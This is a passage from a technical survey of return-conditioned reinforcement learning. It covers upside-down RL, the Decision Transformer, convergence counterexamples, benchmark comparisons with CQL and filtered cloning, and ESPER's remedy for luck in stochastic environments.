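On standard control tasks, RCP-A did much better than RCP-R, which performed about as well as reward-weighted regression. RCP-A also beat TRPO and did at least about as well as PPO, but the best reinforcement learning methods outperformed it. When Kumar and colleagues restored the exponential weights in the loss, both variants improved substantially and RCP-A performed much like AWR. In two environments, they also trained both variants on fixed logs of a million steps from a mediocre policy. RCP-A outperformed that policy,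 while RCP-R did about as well as behaviour cloning.

A mismatch between training and use may explain some of RCP-R's weakness. Srivastava and colleagues point out that RCP-R trains on a return-to-go that shrinks during an episode, but is then run with one target fixed for the whole episode. If every step gives a reward of 1, late states appear in the training data only with low targets, but the policy receives a high target in those states when it is run. RCP-A draws a new target at every step.

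Kumar and colleagues report that RCP-A scores 238 ± 1.3 on LunarLander, compared with about 150 for upside-down reinforcement learning. The second figure is out of date, since a later version of the paper by Srivastava and colleagues reports average returns above 200. The two sets of results are also hard to compare because the code and evaluation differ.

### A loop that stops improving

*Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2022) studies what happens when the loop repeats with unlimited data and a perfect fit. Each command is to reach a goal g in h steps. This setting also covers goal-conditioned supervised learning (GCSL), in which Ghosh and colleagues relabel past trajectories with the states they reached and train the agent to imitate them. Ghosh and colleagues had proved that GCSL optimizes a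 lower bound on the chance of reaching the goal, which suggested that it might always converge to the best policy.

Bayes' rule gives the effect of one round:

π_new(a | s, h, g) ∝ Q_avg(s, h, a, g) · π_avg(a | s, h)

Here π_avg is the old policy averaged over the commands the agent was given when it collected the data. Q_avg is the probability of reaching g in h steps after action a, averaged in a similar way. The averages arise because relabelling discards the original command, so an episode in which the agent tried to go left but ended up on the right becomes an example of how to go right.

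Their counterexample has one decision, with two actions and two possible final states, both numbered 0 and 1. Each action leads to the state with the same number with probability α, and to the other state otherwise. Each state is the target of half the commands. The best policy always chooses the action that matches the target, and succeeds with probability α.

Suppose α = 0.6 and the agent starts by choosing at random. Among the episodes that end in state 0, 60% began with action 0. After relabelling and training, the policy therefore chooses action 0 with probability 0.6 when the command asks for state 0, and the same holds for action 1 and state 1. Its success rate is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, slightly better than the original 0.5.

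The second round does not change the policy. The agent now chooses the matching action 60% of the time, but because the commands are balanced, it still takes each action in half of all episodes. The relabelled data therefore have the same proportions as before, and neither more data nor more rounds can improve the policy.

If the agent starts with the optimal policy, it also takes each action half the time overall, so the data are again the same. One round of training reduces its success rate from 0.60 to 0.52. Despite the paper's title, training in this example converges, but to a suboptimal policy.

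Štrupl and colleagues prove more generally that the loop cannot converge to an optimal policy if, one step before the deadline, two goals share no best action and every action has some chance of reaching either goal.

Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, reach a similar conclusion. They relate Q-values to the policies learned by relabelled imitation, and show that existing methods of this kind do not necessarily improve the policy. A simple modification guarantees improvement under some assumptions.

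The formula above suggests one way to avoid the problem, which is to train only on episodes that achieved the command they were given. As Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, show, the averages over commands then disappear and the update becomes

π_new(a | s, h, g) ∝ Q(s, h, a, g) · π_old(a | s, h, g)

This is the convergent, linear form of reward-weighted regression mentioned in the previous section. In the counterexample, the probability of choosing the matching action rises from 50% to 60%, 69% and 77% in the first three rounds, and reaches 98% after ten. But the agent no longer learns from episodes that missed their goal, so it needs more data.

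Keeping the best episodes in the buffer can produce the same update. If returns can only be 0 or 1, the buffer gradually fills with episodes in which the agent was asked for a 1 and got it. With more than two possible returns, keeping the best episodes can do harm. In the two-action example, the buffer eventually contains only winning gambles. The command is then always 3, so the agent gambles every time and gets an average return of 0.75.

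### Stability near deterministic environments

The 2025 analysis by Štrupl and colleagues also explains why the loop often works in practice. In a deterministic environment, the agent can always repeat a recorded success. An action that cannot lead to the goal has a Q_avg of zero, so training removes it, however common it was in the data. With unlimited data from a policy that tries every action, one round finds an optimal policy for every command the agent can fulfil.

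Small amounts of noise reduce performance only slightly. In the counterexample with α = 0.99, the loop settles at a success rate of 0.980, where the best possible is 0.99. Štrupl and colleagues prove that the policy is close to optimal after any finite number of rounds if the environment is close enough to deterministic. For the limit of infinitely many rounds, their proof covers two special cases. In the first, the range of starting states and commands must meet a condition, and in the second, the deterministic environment must have a unique optimal policy.

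In non-deterministic environments, an arbitrarily small change in the environment can abruptly change the policy. Štrupl and colleagues find that this can happen from the second round onwards, when a transition probability rises from zero to slightly above zero.

A variant of the counterexample, again with α = 0.6, shows how this happens. It adds a third goal that neither action can reach and issues all three commands equally often. The first round has no data for the impossible command, so we assume the policy chooses randomly when given it. The other two commands behave as before.

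If action 0 now has a tiny chance of reaching the third goal, every recorded arrival there follows action 0, so after one round the policy always takes action 0 when commanded to reach that goal. This raises the overall share of action 0 from 1/2 to 2/3. After the second round, when the command is to reach state 1, the policy chooses action 0, the wrong action, with probability 57%, up from 40%. Its chance of reaching state 1 falls from 0.52 to 0.49. Making the new transition even rarer would not reduce the jump.

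With α = 1 the same change would do no harm, because action 0 would never lead to state 1 and its Q_avg would still be zero. Policies can also change abruptly near deterministic environments, for example in how they divide probability between two equally good actions, but the chance of reaching the goal changes smoothly.

Štrupl and colleagues obtain a more general result for a regularized loop, which mixes a little of the uniform distribution into the policy after each round:

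π ← (1 − ε) π_new + ε · uniform

Every action then keeps some probability, and the analysis of infinitely many rounds near a deterministic environment no longer requires the two special cases. This version approximates Zheng and colleagues' Online Decision Transformer, which uses a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to predict actions from recent states and desired returns. The method keeps training on data it collects itself, and an entropy term encourages varied actions. The original Decision Transformer corresponds to a single round on a fixed log.

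Regularization does not solve the problem of noise. In the two-goal counterexample with α = 0.6 and ε = 0.1, the policy converges to choosing the matching action 59% of the time. The proofs also assume finitely many states, unlimited data and a perfect fit, so they provide little evidence about how a large network generalizes.

### Schmidhuber's proposal for random environments

Schmidhuber introduced the simple loop for deterministic environments only. For random rewards, he proposes keeping a running average of the immediate reward for each state and action, and relabelling segments with the sum of these averages instead of the rewards the agent received. In the two-action example, every gamble would get the label 0.75, whether it won or lost, and every safe action would get the label 1. A request for 1, the highest label, would then always produce the safe action.

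Srivastava and colleagues nevertheless used observed returns in somewhat random environments. They argue that many practical problems are only mildly random, and that an agent can often recover from bad luck by responding to the state it reaches. Their success in TakeCover partly supports this, but they acknowledge that more random environments need a way to check which commands are feasible.

When the next state is also random, averaging immediate rewards is not enough, because the label must account for states the agent might have reached but did not. Schmidhuber suggests computing expected returns by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the values of later states. He concedes that this "essentially adopts central aspects" of traditional reinforcement learning. The network would still learn by supervised prediction, but its commands would depend on value estimates.

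## Decision Transformer: the return as an input token

The Decision Transformer is a sequence model used as a return-conditioned policy. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) writes out recorded episodes as sequences of returns, states and actions, and trains a transformer to predict the actions. The method resembles upside-down reinforcement learning, but it learns from a fixed log instead of collecting its own data, and its command specifies a return but no horizon. The network reads a stretch of the episode's history as well as the current state.

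### The sequence and the loss

Each recorded step contributes three tokens: the return-to-go R̂ₜ, the state sₜ and the action aₜ. A trajectory becomes

R̂₁, s₁, a₁, R̂₂, s₂, a₂, …, R̂_T, s_T, a_T

Chen and colleagues use returns-to-go instead of the rewards themselves because the user needs a way to ask for future reward.

The network takes the last K steps as input, with three tokens per step: the return, the state and the action. K was 20 on most of the simulated locomotion tasks and 30 or 50 on Atari games. Separate linear layers turn returns, states and actions into vectors of equal length. For images, a convolutional network does this instead. The model then adds a learned vector to each token for its time step.

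The vectors then pass through layers of self-attention. Each layer computes a query q, a key k and a value v from every token's vector, and outputs for token i a weighted average of the values:

zᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ vⱼ, where wᵢⱼ is proportional to exp(qᵢ · kⱼ)

A token gets a large weight when its key matches the query. A causal mask limits the average to token i and earlier tokens. The model predicts aₜ from its output at the position of sₜ, so the prediction can use R̂ₜ, sₜ and everything earlier in the window, but not aₜ or any later token.

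Only the actions count in the loss, which for discrete actions is

L(θ) = − Σₜ log π_θ(aₜ | R̂ₜ, sₜ, earlier tokens in the window)

For continuous actions, Chen and colleagues use the squared error instead. The network then outputs a single action, and the best fit is the average of the recorded actions for those inputs. If the log contains two different ways of getting the same return, the average may match neither. Also training the model to predict states and returns did not improve its performance.

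To run the policy, the user chooses a target return and repeats three steps until the episode ends:

1. Give the model the target, the current state and the recent history, and take the action it predicts.
2. Subtract the reward received from the target.
3. Append the action, the new target and the new state to the sequence, and drop anything older than K steps.

If all the reward comes at the end, the return token stays the same throughout the episode.

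### Shortest paths from random walks

Chen and colleagues introduce the idea with a small navigation problem. An agent moves around a directed graph of 20 nodes and gets a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches a goal node. The return-to-go is therefore minus the number of steps remaining. The log contains 1,000 random walks of 10 steps each, with no demonstrations of good navigation.

A user who knew that the goal was three steps away could set a target of −3. To remove the need to know the distance, Chen and colleagues also trained the model in this example to predict return tokens. They then shifted those predictions towards short paths by multiplying the probability of a path of k steps by (T + 1 − k)¹⁰, where T = 10 is the maximum length. The multiplier for a two-step path is about 58 times that for a five-step path. A length that never occurred from the current node should still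 get almost no probability, so the agent targets a short path that seems possible given the walks. Kumar and colleagues choose targets for their reward-conditioned policies in a similar way, but use an exponential instead of the tenth power.

The generated paths were nearly as short as the best possible ones. Some appeared whole in the training data, while 15.8% joined parts of different walks. This is striking for a model trained only on random walks, but the conditions were favourable. Moves on the graph are deterministic, so the agent can repeat a lucky walk exactly. The model also chooses a new return at every node, which probably helps it switch between walks. The other experiments use a fixed target instead. Later work found that Decision Transformers often fail to combine trajectories.

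### The 2021 results

Chen and colleagues mainly compared Decision Transformer with conservative Q-learning (CQL), an offline method that trains a Q-function by bootstrapping and deliberately keeps its estimates low. On Atari, they used 1% of a standard log, or 500,000 of the 50 million steps recorded while an earlier agent was learning. A score of 0 corresponds to random play and 100 to a professional player. The cloning columns show results for the same transformer without return tokens.

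| Game | Decision Transformer | CQL | Cloning, all data | Cloning, top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 ± 97.5 | 211.1 | 138.9 ± 61.7 | 28.5 ± 8.2 |
| Qbert | 15.4 ± 11.4 | 104.2 | 17.3 ± 14.7 | 6.6 ± 1.7 |
| Pong | 106.1 ± 8.1 | 111.9 | 85.2 ± 20.0 | 2.5 ± 0.2 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 ± 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.1 ± 0.3 | 1.1 ± 0.2 |

The locomotion tests used D4RL, a public collection of offline logs. Its "medium" logs come from a half-trained policy, its "medium-replay" logs from everything an agent did while reaching that level, and its "medium-expert" logs from a mixture of medium and expert behaviour. The Decision Transformer averaged 74.7 across three simulated robots and these three kinds of log, on a scale where 100 is expert performance. CQL averaged 63.9, plain cloning 46.4 and advantage-weighted regression 34.3.

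Decision Transformer's lead over CQL disappeared in later tests. Chen and colleagues had taken CQL's scores from its original paper, which used an older version of the logs. Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021) reran CQL on the corrected version in *RvS*, and it averaged 80.6 on the same nine logs. Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues (2023) also found CQL ahead of Decision Transformer, by 83.6 to 77.5, in *When should we prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*

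### How much is filtering

Chen and colleagues also asked whether their model was simply imitating the good part of the data. To find out, they cloned only the top 10%, 25% or 40% of the recorded steps, ranked by episode return, a baseline they named percentile behaviour cloning. On eight D4RL-style logs, from four simulated robots with medium and medium-replay data, the averages were:

| Method | Average score |
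|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 54.9 |
| Cloning, top 10% | 56.7 |
| Cloning, top 25% | 52.7 |
| Cloning, top 40% | 49.4 |
| Cloning, all data | 39.5 |

(The paper gives the Decision Transformer's average as 56.1, but the eight scores it lists average 54.9.)

On these logs, filtering alone can explain the whole improvement over plain cloning. The two methods still differed on individual logs. On the medium-replay log for a hopping robot, the Decision Transformer scored 82.7 and the 10% filter 70.6. On the one for a reaching arm, the filter scored higher, with 33.1 against 18.0.

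Finding the best target return requires trial runs in the environment, just as finding the best percentage for the filter does. Chen and colleagues don't consider the filter a realistic method because of these trial runs, but they set the target for one robot at half the expert level because that worked better. Emmons and colleagues tuned the target for every task.

On all four Atari games, cloning only the top 10% of the log, which is just 50,000 steps, did worse than cloning all of it. This suggests that the network needed the extra examples even when the play in them was poor. The return token lets a model train on all the data while still separating good play from bad. The Atari results are the paper's best evidence that return conditioning does more than filter the data. The size of the benefit over plain cloning is uncertain, though, because there were only three training runs per game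 and their scores varied widely.

### Return conditioning without the transformer

Emmons and colleagues replaced the transformer with an ordinary network that has two hidden layers of 1,024 units and no access to the history. They coined the name RvS, for "reinforcement learning via supervised learning", and tested two versions. One receives the current state and a desired average reward over the remaining steps, and the other receives a goal state instead of a return. Here are their average scores by group of tasks:

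| Method | Locomotion (12 logs) | AntMaze (6 logs) | Kitchen (3 logs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 39.6 | 16.7 | 51.5 |
| Filtered cloning | 56.2 | 41.4 | 36.7 |
| Decision Transformer | 57.0 | 19.8 | – |
| RvS with a return | 54.7 | 25.6 | 1.0 |
| RvS with a goal | – | 53.5 | 54.0 |
| CQL, rerun | 63.0 | 11.4 | 18.9 |
| CQL, published | – | 50.6 | 48.2 |

In AntMaze, a four-legged robot has to walk to a given place in a maze, and in Kitchen, a robot arm has to complete several household tasks. Rawat takes the locomotion results as a sign that the benefit comes from return conditioning and not the transformer. The table supports the claim about the transformer better than the claim about return conditioning, since filtered cloning does about as well on locomotion without a return input. In AntMaze, filtered cloning does much better than either return-conditioned method. Conditioning on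 a goal worked best there, but it requires knowing how the task defines its reward.

The small network needed careful tuning. It generally had to be wider than is common in reinforcement learning, presumably because it has to represent the poor policies in the log as well as the good ones. On some tasks it also needed regularization to prevent overfitting. Emmons and colleagues suggest that earlier experiments with return conditioning may have done worse because nobody had properly explored this combination of width and regularization.

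Prediction error on held-out data, the usual guide to choosing settings in supervised learning, was also unreliable for tuning in the Kitchen tasks. Settings with almost the same held-out error led to returns that differed by a factor of up to 1.4. A small error in predicting recorded actions can change the return greatly or hardly at all, depending on where it occurs, so the only reliable check was to run the policy.

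### When a Decision Transformer is worth using

Bhargava and colleagues compared the Decision Transformer with CQL and plain cloning under several conditions. In one test, they moved all the reward to the end of each episode and left the recorded states and actions unchanged. They also used Robomimic, a set of robot manipulation tasks, with logs from partly trained agents.

| Tasks | Rewards | Decision Transformer | CQL | Cloning |
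|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | At every step | 77.5 | 83.6 | 38.7 |
| D4RL locomotion | At the end only | 76.6 | 40.8 | 38.7 |
| Robomimic | At every step | 89.6 | 35.2 | 57.2 |
| Robomimic | At the end only | 88.2 | 30.0 | 57.2 |

Delaying the rewards halved CQL's score on locomotion, probably because bootstrapping must then pass the reward back through many more steps. The Decision Transformer's score barely changed. It needed about the top 20% of the log to reach its best score, while CQL needed about 5%. Adding poor episodes never lowered the Decision Transformer's score but sometimes lowered CQL's. Bhargava and colleagues recommend the Decision Transformer when rewards are sparse and the data poor, and prefer it or plain cloning for long tasks and human demonstrations. They recommend CQL when poor data come from a very random environment.

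Their main comparison did not include filtered cloning, so Omori, Dong and Ross (2025) added it in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* On the locomotion logs with delayed rewards, they cloned the top 10% of episodes with a small ordinary network. This scored 78.2 on average, against 75.4 for the Decision Transformer, and scored higher on seven of the nine logs. On two Robomimic tasks, cloning only the successful episodes succeeded 89% of the time on average, against 86% for the Decision Transformer. Filtered cloning also used about half as many parameters and trained three times faster.

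Most of the difference in scores comes from one log, the medium-replay log for the hopping robot, where the filter won by 93.5 to 71.6. Without that log, the two methods score almost the same, so the one that needs more compute still has no clear advantage.

Omori and colleagues' explanation is that when an episode can only succeed or fail, the return token only marks which episodes were good, and a filter uses the same information. They also trained a Decision Transformer on the filtered locomotion data, and its average fell to 72.9. They take this as a sign that the model learns something from poor episodes, though apparently not enough to beat the filter. Their conclusion covers tasks where the agent observes the state directly, so it does not contradict the Atari results, where the input is images and the data are scarce.

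### What the target return does

*Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) explains that a Decision Transformer ideally represents a family of policies, one for each target return. When Chen and colleagues varied the target over a wide range, the requested and achieved returns were highly correlated on every task. The model came close to the ideal in Pong and for two of the simulated robots, where the two returns matched almost exactly.

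Emmons and colleagues found a clear exception in a log that combined data from a medium and an expert policy for a walking robot. Whatever the target, their return-conditioned network achieved one of only two levels of return, corresponding to the two policies. A target of 100 produced a return of about 70, and a target of 110 produced about 105. The target seemed to determine which group of demonstrations the network imitated. In their test, Chen and colleagues used medium-replay logs for locomotion, which cover many stages of an agent's training and so probably contain a more continuous range of returns. Adjusting the target seems to adjust the return gradually only where the data contain the intermediate behaviour.

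Targets higher than any return in the data are a separate problem, because the formula in the opening section gives no result for a return that never occurred. Rawat notes that the training objective doesn't constrain the policy's behaviour there. Users often choose such targets anyway. Chen and colleagues asked for about five times the best recorded return in Qbert and Seaquest. Subtracting rewards during the episode was unlikely to bring so high a target back into the recorded range, so the model was extrapolating throughout. Some targets above the best recorded return did produce better play than any recorded episode in Seaquest, but in Qbert the Decision Transformer did no better than plain cloning.

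*Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that practitioners still usually start with a target return above the theoretical maximum, but that setting it too high or too low generally hurts performance. Even a target within the data can mislead when high returns depend on luck. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) notes that earlier offline tests mostly used deterministic or nearly deterministic environments, where this problem hardly arises.

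### The history of return tokens

The Decision Transformer reads every return token in its window, including those from earlier steps. In *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that the earlier tokens are redundant. Two successive return tokens differ by the reward received between them, so the full set is equivalent to the latest token, which concerns the future, plus a list of past rewards. In the standard model of a decision problem, the observations and actions so far already provide all the available information about the current state, so the past rewards add nothing.

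They tested this in two ways on the nine D4RL locomotion logs. First, they hid the old return tokens from an otherwise unchanged Decision Transformer, which raised its average score only from 75.0 to 75.3. Second, they built a version whose transformer reads only observations and actions, and used the latest return to rescale and shift the transformer's output just before the action prediction. This version averaged 82.6, although nearly half of the total gain came from a single log.

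Hiding the old tokens made almost no difference, which supports the claim that they are redundant. The results are weaker evidence for the paper's stronger claim that the old tokens do harm, because hiding them should have helped much more if they were the main problem. The gain seems to come largely from giving the latest return a more direct influence on the action. In the sliding-tile game 2048, which has random events and sparse rewards, all three versions scored the same.

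*Beyond Autoregressive RTG*, by the same group, offers some evidence against the redundancy argument. On tasks with a simulated human-like hand, the rescaling and shifting method worked badly, but a version that combined the states with the whole sequence of returns did much better. The group's explanation is that rewards on these tasks can jump after a tiny change in the state, so past rewards reveal events that the network has trouble detecting from the states alone. This version averaged 53.1, against 32.2 for the standard Decision Transformer, when the best of eight variants was chosen separately for each log. The best single variant averaged 48.3. A simpler version, which attached each step's return to that step's state before passing them to the transformer, averaged up to 45.6, so the way the return enters the network seems to account for much of the difference. The evidence that the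 history itself helps is only suggestive.

### Attention and credit assignment

Chen and colleagues claim that transformers "can perform credit assignment directly via self-attention", while bootstrapping spreads rewards slowly from step to step. They tested this in a grid world called Key-to-Door. The agent starts in a room with a key, passes through an empty room, and ends in a room with a door. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the door, but only if it picked up the key in the first room. The training logs contain only random behaviour.

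| Method | Success with 1,000 episodes | Success with 10,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 71.8% | 94.6% |
| Cloning of successful episodes | 69.9% | 95.1% |
| CQL | 13.1% | 13.3% |
| Cloning of all episodes | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| Random actions | 3.1% | 3.1% |

The Decision Transformer clearly learned to pick up the key, and CQL mostly did not. But filtered cloning did equally well without return tokens, even though the smaller log, with a success rate of 3.1%, contained only about 31 successful episodes for it to learn from.

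In a simplified version of the task, a random agent picks up the key half the time and later reaches the door one time in five, whether or not it has the key. It therefore reaches the door with the key, and earns the reward, in one episode in ten. By the formula in the opening section, a policy conditioned on a return of 1 picks up the key with probability (1/2)(1/5)/(1/10) = 1. The length of the empty room makes no difference, because the return for the first action already includes the final reward.

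The causal mask makes it hard to attribute this link to attention. When the model predicts the action in the key room, it cannot attend to the door or the reward, because both come later. Its only information about them is the return token beside the current state, which Chen and colleagues computed before training. The network still has to learn which actions go with which returns, and this is not trivial, because a successful episode also contains many useless moves with the same label. But a network without attention can learn the same association, and so can plain cloning if the episodes are first filtered by return.

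To study attention directly, Chen and colleagues modified the model to predict returns as well as actions. Its estimate of the chance of success changed as events unfolded, and its attention concentrated on the moments when the agent picked up the key or reached the door. This shows that attention can pick out the past event that explains a likely reward, which is useful for a critic. The success rates in the table don't depend on this ability, because they came from the original model, which predicts only actions.

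Attention does matter in other ways. On Atari, cutting the history to a single step reduced the Decision Transformer's score from 106.1 to 2.5 in Pong and from 267.5 to 73.9 in Breakout. Chen and colleagues suggest that the history helps the model identify which of the many policies in the log produced the recorded actions. Identifying the policy would make the next action easier to predict, but it is not credit assignment. Training a network without attention on Key-to-Door, with the same return labels, would be a more decisive test of attention's role in credit assignment. Emmons and colleagues trained networks without attention, but not on Key-to-Door.

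## The gambling task: why return conditioning fails when outcomes depend on chance

The Decision Transformer did well on tasks where an action in a given state almost always has the same result. When results depend on chance, a return-conditioned policy can copy decisions that led to high returns only through luck, and more data does not correct the mistake. Several research groups analysed this problem in 2022 and proposed fixes.

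### Three actions

Paster, McIlraith and Ba illustrate the problem in *You Can't Count on Luck* with a one-step gambling task. The data come from a policy that took each of three actions a third of the time.

| Action | Payoff | Mean payoff |
|---|---|---|
| a₀ | A gain or a loss | −5 |
| a₁ | 1 or −6, equally often | −2.5 |
| a₂ | Always 1 | 1 |

The best policy always takes a₂. Suppose the user asks for a return of 1. In the data, that return followed every a₂ and half of the a₁ actions, so the episodes with a return of 1 contain a₂ twice as often as a₁. The trained policy therefore takes a₂ with probability 2/3 and a₁ with probability 1/3. But a₁ still loses half the time, so the policy's mean return is

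(2/3)(1) + (1/3)(−2.5) = −0.17

The user asked for a return that the agent could have obtained with certainty. The policy still does better than plain cloning, which averages −2.17. Asking for a₀'s winning payoff does worse than both, because the policy then always takes a₀ and averages −5.

These figures assume unlimited data and a perfect fit, so a larger log would only bring a network closer to −0.17. Paster and colleagues trained a Decision Transformer on 100,000 recorded steps, and with the best target they found, it averaged −0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.24 over three training runs.

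### The two-action example

In the two-action example, a safe action pays 1 and a gamble pays 3 with probability 1/4 and otherwise 0. The formula for the return-conditioned policy gives the probability of gambling when the user asks for 3:

(1/2)(1/4) / (1/8) = 1

The other two targets follow in the same way.

| Requested return | Probability of the gamble | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.75 |
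| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.75 |

Conditioning on the best recorded return produces the same policy as conditioning on the worst, because only the gamble leads to either. Both policies earn less than plain cloning, which earns 0.875. Sampled-return weights similarly biased advantage-weighted regression toward the gamble, but the temperature controlled the strength of that bias.

Conditioning on a return of 1 gives the optimal policy, but only because the gamble never returns exactly 1. In the three-action task, a₁ sometimes returns 1, so conditioning on 1 fails. Choosing a target therefore works only if some return comes only from good actions and the user knows which return that is. The common rule of conditioning on the highest return in the data sets the target to 3.

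### What conditioning on a return selects

Conditioning on a return g changes the distribution of actions, which is its purpose. It also changes the distribution of what happens after each action. By Bayes' rule, among recorded steps that led to a return of g, the next state s′ follows action a with probability

P(s′ | s, a, g) = P(s′ | s, a) · P(g | s, a, s′) / P(g | s, a)

This has the same form as the formula for the actions. A high g makes lucky transitions more common in the selected data, just as it makes good actions more common. The policy can reproduce the change in the actions, because it chooses them, but it can't control the transitions. In the two-action example, every gamble in an episode with a return of 3 wins, but when the policy gambles, it wins one time in four.

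Paster and colleagues turn this into a theorem about which outcomes a conditioned policy can deliver. Let I(τ) be any summary of a trajectory τ, such as its return or its final state, and suppose the user asks for the value z. They call z consistently achievable if the expected distance between the requested and achieved values is zero, which means that the policy always produces a trajectory with I(τ) = z. The theorem assumes unlimited data and a policy that uses the whole history. For any z that occurs in the data from the starting state, z is consistently achievable if and only if, at every step,

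P(sₜ | s₀, a₀, …, aₜ₋₁) = P(sₜ | s₀, a₀, …, aₜ₋₁, I(τ) = z)

Both probabilities refer to the data. Once the history is known, learning that the episode ended in z must give no further information about the next state.

The proof factors a trajectory's probability into action probabilities and transition probabilities. The conditioned policy copies the action probabilities of the episodes with outcome z. If the environment's transition probabilities also match those in these episodes, the policy generates the same distribution of episodes, so it always achieves z. Conversely, if the policy always achieves z, conditioning its own episodes on z excludes none of them, so the transition probabilities must already match.

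In the two-action example, a return of 1 passes the test because the safe action leads to it with or without the condition. A return of 3 fails because conditioning on it raises the gamble's chance of winning from 1/4 to 1. In a deterministic environment, every recorded outcome passes.

An earlier version of the theorem allowed policies that depend only on the current state. Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) refuted it in *Dichotomy of Control* with an example that involves no chance in the environment, and the theorem was corrected to require that the policy use the whole history. In the example, an agent makes two decisions in a row, each 0 or 1, and the label z groups the episodes (0, 0) and (1, 1) together. Under that label, both actions are equally common at each step. A policy without memory therefore picks each action at random, and half the time it produces (0, 1) or (1, 0),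 which have a different label. A policy that remembers its first action can repeat it and so always produce an episode with the right label.

### How much chance is too much

Few environments are perfectly deterministic, so it matters how quickly the method degrades as chance enters. Theorem 1 of Brandfonbrener and colleagues gives a bound for unlimited data:

E[f(s₁)] − J(π_f) ≤ ε (1/α_f + 2) H²

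The symbols have these meanings:

- f(s) is the return requested in state s, and f(s₁) is the request at the start. The request must fall by each reward received, as it does in the Decision Transformer.
- J(π_f) is the expected return of the policy that follows these requests, so the left side is the average shortfall.
- H is the number of steps in an episode, with each reward between 0 and 1.
- ε limits the randomness. After any state and action, the reward or the next state departs from a fixed rule with probability at most ε. The starting state may be random.
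- α_f measures coverage. From every starting state, the behaviour policy obtains exactly the requested return with probability at least α_f.

The main term follows from a rough argument. The chance that an episode contains any departure from the fixed rule is at most εH. The episodes that achieved the requested return may be only a fraction α_f of the data, so departures can be up to 1/α_f times as common among them. If each episode with a departure reduces the return by at most H, the expected loss is at most εH²/α_f. Rare returns are risky targets because luck may account for a large share of the few episodes that achieved them.

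When ε = 0, the bound is zero, so return conditioning is optimal if the requested return is the best achievable from each starting state and occurs in the data. Even a small ε can make the bound uninformative, because the shortfall can never exceed H. For an episode of 100 steps and a requested return that one in ten recorded episodes achieved, the theorem is informative only when ε is below 1/1,200. The theorem describes the worst case, so return conditioning may still work in many environments with more randomness than this.

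Brandfonbrener and colleagues use three one-step examples to show that the worst case can occur. In each, ε is a small probability.

The first example has a single action, which gives a return of 1 with probability ε and 0 otherwise. A policy conditioned on a return of 1 therefore gets ε on average. Here α_f = ε, so the bound is 1 + 2ε, close to the actual shortfall of 1 − ε. The policy is optimal because there is only one action, but the requested return is a very poor prediction of the result.

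In the second, the choice of action matters. One action always gives a return of 1 − ε, and the other gives 1 with probability ε and otherwise 0. Both actions appear equally often in the data. As in the two-action example, requesting the maximum return makes the policy gamble every time, and here its mean return is only ε. Requesting 1 − ε solves the problem, because only the safe action gives that return.

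In the third example, no request solves it. A good action pays 1 with probability 1 − ε, a poor action pays 1 with probability ε, and both otherwise pay 0. The behaviour policy took the good action only with probability ε. A request for 1 then produces the good action with probability

ε(1 − ε) / [ε(1 − ε) + (1 − ε)ε] = 1/2

With ε = 0.1, the policy earns 0.5 on average when asked for a return of 1, while always taking the good action would earn 0.9. The poor action rarely succeeded, but the behaviour policy took it so often that it produced as many successes as the good action. The only other recorded return is 0, and asking for 0 produces the good action about 1% of the time. Return conditioning still does much better than plain cloning, which earns 0.18.

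### ESPER: asking for an average

The theorem on achievable outcomes suggests keeping the supervised policy and replacing its label with one that carries no information about luck. Schmidhuber's proposal to relabel segments with average rewards has the same aim, but it needs dynamic programming when the next state is random. Paster and colleagues instead learn a grouping of whole trajectories. Their method is called ESPER, short for environment-stochasticity-independent representations, and it has three phases:

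1. Assign each trajectory to a cluster, using a network trained so that the cluster helps to predict the agent's actions but does not help to predict the next state.
2. Estimate the average return in each cluster.
3. Train a policy to predict the recorded action from the state and this average, and ask it for a high average when running it.

In the first phase, two networks train adversarially. One learns to predict the next state from the history and the cluster, while the clustering network changes the assignments to make that prediction worse. The clustering loss also rewards assignments that help to reconstruct the actions, because otherwise the clustering network could hinder prediction simply by putting every trajectory in one cluster.

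In the two-action example, an ideal clustering puts all the gambles in one group, whether they won or lost, and all the safe actions in another. The labels become 0.75 and 1, so a request for 1 produces the safe action, and the method doesn't need to identify which recorded returns came from skill.

The table gives average scores over three training runs, using the best target for each conditioned policy. The highest possible expected score is 1 on every task.

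| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 (0.2 in the paper's text) | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

In the Connect Four task, the opponent plays perfectly except that it sometimes fails to block the rightmost column. The agent can win reliably by playing well from the start, or it can stack pieces on the right and win quickly if the opponent fails to block. Half the data come from a nearly optimal player and half from a player that always stacks on the right. Winning games of both kinds have a return of 1, so conditioning on that return does not separate good play from a lucky gamble.

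The two figures for the Decision Transformer on this task are inconsistent. The lower one seems more likely to be correct, because a small ordinary network conditioned on returns scored 0.24. ESPER has a large advantage over the Decision Transformer whichever figure is used.

In this version of 2048, the agent gets a reward of 1 for creating a 128 tile. Increasing the training data from 5% of the dataset to all five million steps did not improve the return-conditioned policy, but it brought ESPER's results closer to the requested averages. This is expected if luck causes the failure, because the returns used as labels still depend partly on chance however much data there is.

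ESPER loses little performance in deterministic environments, where each trajectory can have its own cluster and the method reduces to ordinary return conditioning. On nine D4RL locomotion datasets, its average score was 64.2, compared with 62.7 for the Decision Transformer.

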